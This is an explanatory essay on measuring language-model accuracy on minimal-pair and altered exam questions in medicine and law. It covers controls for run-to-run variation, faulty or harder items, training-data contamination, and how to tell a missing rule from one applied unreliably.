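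Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 medical dilemmas. Any two models agreed 79.0% of the time on average. Because the dilemmas had no official answers, the results don't show which models were right when they disagreed, or whether they were right when they agreed.

Researchers should ask each question both with and without the text of the rule. If a model fails only without the text, it may not know the rule or may be following another jurisdiction's rule. If it also fails with the text, it has either misread the facts or misapplied the rule. Researchers should keep the instructions and narration style the same across all versions, given how much these affected verdicts on the Reddit posts, and run each version several times.

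The set would have to be much larger than Sokol's tests to compare models reliably. If a model got every version right in 70% of 100 cases, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. With 400 cases, it would be about 4.5.

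## Other reasons why accuracy can fall

A model can lose accuracy on altered questions even if it uses the facts as well as it did on the originals. Its answers may vary from run to run, the altered questions may be faulty or harder, or the model may have memorised the originals. Researchers need a different control for each of these causes.

### Random variation

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently each time. On 100 questions, it gets about 80 right. If researchers ask those 80 again without changing a word, it will get about 64 right, so its accuracy on them falls from 100% to about 80%. If they ask all 100 again, its total stays at about 80, because it also gets about 16 of the other 20 right.

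This affects any measure that includes only questions a model first got right, such as the bias trap rate in *MedEinst*. The size of the effect depends on how the model's uncertainty is spread across the questions. These three hypothetical models all have an average accuracy of 80%.

| Chance of answering correctly | Second-run accuracy on questions first answered correctly | Drop without any edit (points) |
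|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% | 20 |
| 100% on half, 60% on the other half | 85% | 15 |
| 100% on four fifths, 0% on the rest | 100% | 0 |

Kim and Jung reduced the problem by keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly in every run. Requiring three correct runs would cut the second model's drop from 15 points to 7, but it wouldn't reduce the first model's drop, because that model is equally likely to answer any of the questions correctly. The safer control is to run the unedited questions again and subtract any drop in accuracy from the drop on the edited questions.

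Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that one answer before an edit and one after can't show that the edit had an effect. They collect many answers to each version, then compare how much the answers to the original differ from each other with how much they differ from the answers to the altered version. They repeatedly shuffle which answers belong to which version to find out whether chance could explain the result.

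Counting how often a model picks each option is enough to test whether its answers to two versions of an exam question differ by more than chance. If a model picks C in 18 of 20 runs on the original and 11 of 20 on the altered version, randomly shuffling the 40 answers between the versions would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

A control is still needed when the temperature is set to 0. The model may then repeat its answer exactly, but if it gives two options almost equal probability, an extra comma could change its answer. A trivial edit to the question is therefore a better baseline than a second run with the original wording.

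Repeated runs can't make up for having too few questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only the first, which is usually the larger when two models answer the same questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models would have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if researchers ran each question once and compared only the overall scores. Comparing the models' answers question by question and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

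### The chance benchmark for minimal pairs

Random errors also lower paired accuracy, because a model has two chances to slip. Write *p* for its accuracy on the original questions and *q* for its accuracy on the altered ones. If success on one version has no bearing on success on the other,

- expected paired accuracy = *p* × *q*

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases in *MedEinst* correctly. If the altered cases were equally hard and its results on the two versions were independent, it would diagnose both correctly in about 29% of pairs (0.543²). It did so in 15.8%. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro (28.7% expected, 11.0% actual) and narrower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.7% expected, 12.4% actual).

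Reading the shortfall as fixation on the old diagnosis depends on the assumption of equal difficulty. Chen and colleagues don't report *q*, GPT-5's accuracy on all the altered cases. Among the pairs whose original GPT-5 got right, it got 29% of the altered cases right. If it did equally well on the other altered cases, *q* is 29%, the product is exactly 15.8%, and there is no shortfall. The published figures are consistent with any *q* from 15.8% to 61.5%. Fixation predicts that getting the original right made GPT-5 less likely to get the altered case right, which is true only if *q* is above 29%.

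The benchmark also depends on the two results being independent, which is unlikely. Suppose a model gets 90% of cases right for half the diseases and 20% for the other half. Its accuracy is 55% on each version, so the product is about 30%, but its expected paired accuracy is 42.5%. Uneven knowledge therefore raises paired accuracy above the product, so a model could show some fixation even when its paired accuracy matches the product.

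Both accuracies are available for the prescribing questions by Hou and colleagues. For five of the seven models in the earlier table, paired accuracy is within about 2 points of the product. It is 5 points below the product for GPT-5 and 10 points below for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough because the accuracies and the pairs seem to cover slightly different sets of questions.

Paired accuracy that matches the product of *p* and *q* doesn't rule out a problem with the model, either. A model that always gave a warning would score 100% when the rule applies and 0% when it doesn't, so both the product and its paired accuracy would be zero. Comparing the two can reveal fixation on particular cases, but a blanket habit like this one appears in the gap between *p* and *q*.

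### Faulty and harder questions

Many multiple-choice questions have defects before anyone alters them. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 public test sets, including MMLU, against 19 rules for writing exam questions. The most common faults included unclear stems and implausible distractors. Ten models averaged 75% accuracy on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the faulty questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first.

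The two groups contain different questions, so the faulty ones may be harder for other reasons. The automated judges also make mistakes. On the writing rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, but a program that found no faults would have agreed 74% of the time. The rules also count any use of "none of the above" as a fault, although researchers may include it deliberately.

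Revisions also introduce new faults, which is the more worrying result for studies of altered questions. MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, has extra options written by language models and intended to be wrong. The ten models averaged 63% on it, compared with 79% on MMLU. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

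Suppose a model would otherwise have answered those extra 12% of questions correctly, but now picks the unofficial correct answer half the time. It would lose 6 of the 16 points without any gap in its knowledge.

Asking a model to repair flawed questions doesn't reliably help. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from the TruthfulQA set, along with a list of the rules each question broke. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions gained a new error. Using a model to reword exam questions, as Reddy and Karmakar did, could also introduce errors.

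An altered question can also be sound but require an extra step. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over letter puzzles, such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. They did worse when Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, and the two researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which models do poorly without software tools. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

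If an altered question adds an extra step, researchers can control for it by testing that step separately. For the indirect versions of the law questions, they could ask the models what each description refers to. If a model can't identify the ABA Model Rules from the description, its wrong answer is weak evidence of how it applies them.

Experts can catch faulty questions, but they should answer each question before seeing the official answer, which the model judges in *MedEinst* did not do. They also need to check a fairly large sample. If experts check 100 altered questions and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 3%.

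Human scores are a control for difficulty, because an edit that makes a question harder for everyone should lower them too. Removing the answer options had this effect in FreeMedQA. The physicians' scores on mARC-QA can't be used as a control, because that test has no unaltered versions of its questions.

People can also fail after a one-word change. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. Most people knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but many got the answer wrong when the soup was on a table, where it gets colder. When a small edit meant that the usual outcome no longer followed, human accuracy fell from 92% to 79% on problems about changes of state and from 88% to 70% on problems about actions. Across all the problems, people averaged 71% and GPT-5.2 87%. Doctors working in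 their own field would probably be more careful, but these results are a good reason to measure the drop in human accuracy instead of assuming it is zero.

Comparing models with people is fair only if both get similar help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

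### Contamination

A model that has memorised a question may do better on the original but not on the altered version, so contamination alone can cause a drop in accuracy. This is hard to study in commercial models because outsiders don't know what was in their training data. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They planted some test questions in the training text between 1 and 256 times and left out others. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same text without the planted material.

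One of the test sets, WinoGrande, consists of minimal pairs. For example, "The vase didn't fit in the crate because the ___ was too big" might be paired with the same sentence ending in "too small". The answer is the vase in the first and the crate in the second. Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each pair. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. Memorising one answer had made them more likely to get its partner wrong, as it would for the hypothetical repeater.

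The memorised answers didn't help in a new format either. When the researchers planted multiple-choice questions in the training data and then tested the models on fill-in-the-blank versions, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. In another experiment, models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions did no better than guessing on the originals. That result is weaker evidence, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%.

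Wei and colleagues got a different result with facts about people. They added biographies of invented people to the models' training data, as exact copies for some models and as paraphrases for others. Given only a name, the larger model was better at picking out the person's details if it had trained on paraphrases, at least when there were many paraphrases. The varied wording seems to have taught it facts that it could use in new contexts.

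Memorising an exam question is different from knowing a rule well. A model that has memorised the Roth question has learned to associate C with that text, which doesn't help when the question is altered so that the killing hasn't happened yet. A model that has learned about Rule 1.6 from textbooks, court decisions and bar opinions, as lawyers do, has knowledge that applies to both versions. *BenchMarker* makes the same distinction, and counts a question as contaminated only if the question itself is online, not just the knowledge needed to answer it.

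Researchers can test whether contamination caused a drop by making the same edits to questions that were never public or were written after the model's training ended. If accuracy falls as much on these, memorisation can't explain most of the drop. When Sánchez Salido and colleagues ran such a test, accuracy fell almost as much on the unpublished questions as on MMLU.

The *HUBBLE* experiments show that memorisation can produce this kind of failure, but not how often this happens in large models. The experiments' 8-billion-parameter models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. A larger model may already have learned the rule behind a question it has memorised, and could then answer both the original and the altered version correctly.

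### Lacking a rule or applying it unreliably

Researchers also disagree about what a drop in accuracy means if it remains after all these controls. *Semantic Deception* (2025), which tested models on problems with altered symbols, takes their failures as further evidence that language models "do not possess genuine reasoning capacities". *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) disguised logic problems without changing their structure, and performance fell by an average of 28.8% across six models. The paper attributes this drop to models relying heavily on memorisation rather than reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that people can adapt to a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist, while a model may fail.

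Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning behind such claims in *Deflating Deflationism*. A model with a given ability should succeed on every task that the ability is enough for. If it fails on some of them, the ability is no longer the best explanation for its successes. They accept that this reasoning can count against a model, but only if no other explanation of the failures is equally good.

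They give the Moses illusion as an example of another explanation. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason about the story. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) makes the related point that a maths teacher can mark a pupil's inference as incorrect without deciding that the pupil made no inference.

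A network can also learn a rule and still fail to apply it. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which small networks learned a general method for modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for hours on a clock, but memorised answers interfered with the method for part of their training. A familiar diagnosis could similarly override a rule that a medical model has learned. This would fit GPT-5's results on *MedEinst*, where it mentioned the decisive finding in most of the cases it got wrong, but confirming it would take experiments on the model's internal workings.

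Studdiford and Lupyan agree that knowing a rule doesn't guarantee applying it consistently. Some people who can explain the difference between odd and even numbers still mistake 798 for an odd number. But Studdiford and Lupyan think people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday problems. They therefore don't conclude that models reason by abstract rules, or treat similar errors in people and models as evidence that either has a rule it failed to apply.

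A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model isn't reasoning. GPT-5 got both versions right in some of the *MedEinst* pairs, which a model that ignored every edit could not do. But if every failure can be blamed on some interference, no result could show that a model lacks the rule. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more moderate position on moral questions, treating inconsistent answers as evidence against *robust* moral competence.

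The two explanations do make different predictions, which researchers could test on the altered questions that a model gets wrong.

| Test | If the model lacks the rule | If it applies the rule unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the altered question 30 times | Mostly the same wrong answer | A mixture of right and wrong answers |
| Point out the changed fact without stating the rule | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
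| State the rule without pointing out the fact | Clear improvement | Some errors remain |
| Use new minimal pairs under the same rule | Rarely right on both versions | Often right on both versions |

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) already used the first test on general questions, including MMLU. They collected at least 30 answers per question and split each model's error into bias (a tendency to give the same wrong answer) and variance (inconsistency between answers). Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer.

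Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can correct some errors of that kind. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs, the majority answer from 15 runs will be correct about 95% of the time. If it is right in only 30% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a majority vote lowers its accuracy.

Consistent errors are harder to interpret, because a strong habit can also produce the same wrong answer every time. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people tended to repeat their mistakes when given problems they had already got wrong. The first test therefore has to be used with the other three.

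No study described so far ran all four tests on professional questions, but studies of mathematics problems and logic puzzles provide related evidence. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that trivial edits to mathematics problems changed between 28.8% and 45.1% of three models' answers. It traced many of Llama-3-8B's failures to particular parts of the network and reported recovery in 43 of 60 cases, which suggests that the model often had what it needed to answer correctly. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), models given altered versions of familiar logic puzzles often gave the solution to the original. Prompts that made them reason in a structured way helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

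In medicine, the closest evidence comes from the system that Chen and colleagues built around Qwen3-32B. Even without what it had learned from other cases, the system raised paired accuracy from 11.9% to 19.9%. The improvement may have come from making the model check each finding against each diagnosis, and so apply knowledge it already had. But the system also searched the medical literature, which could have supplied a rule the model lacked. Running the same checks without the search would help show how much each contributed.
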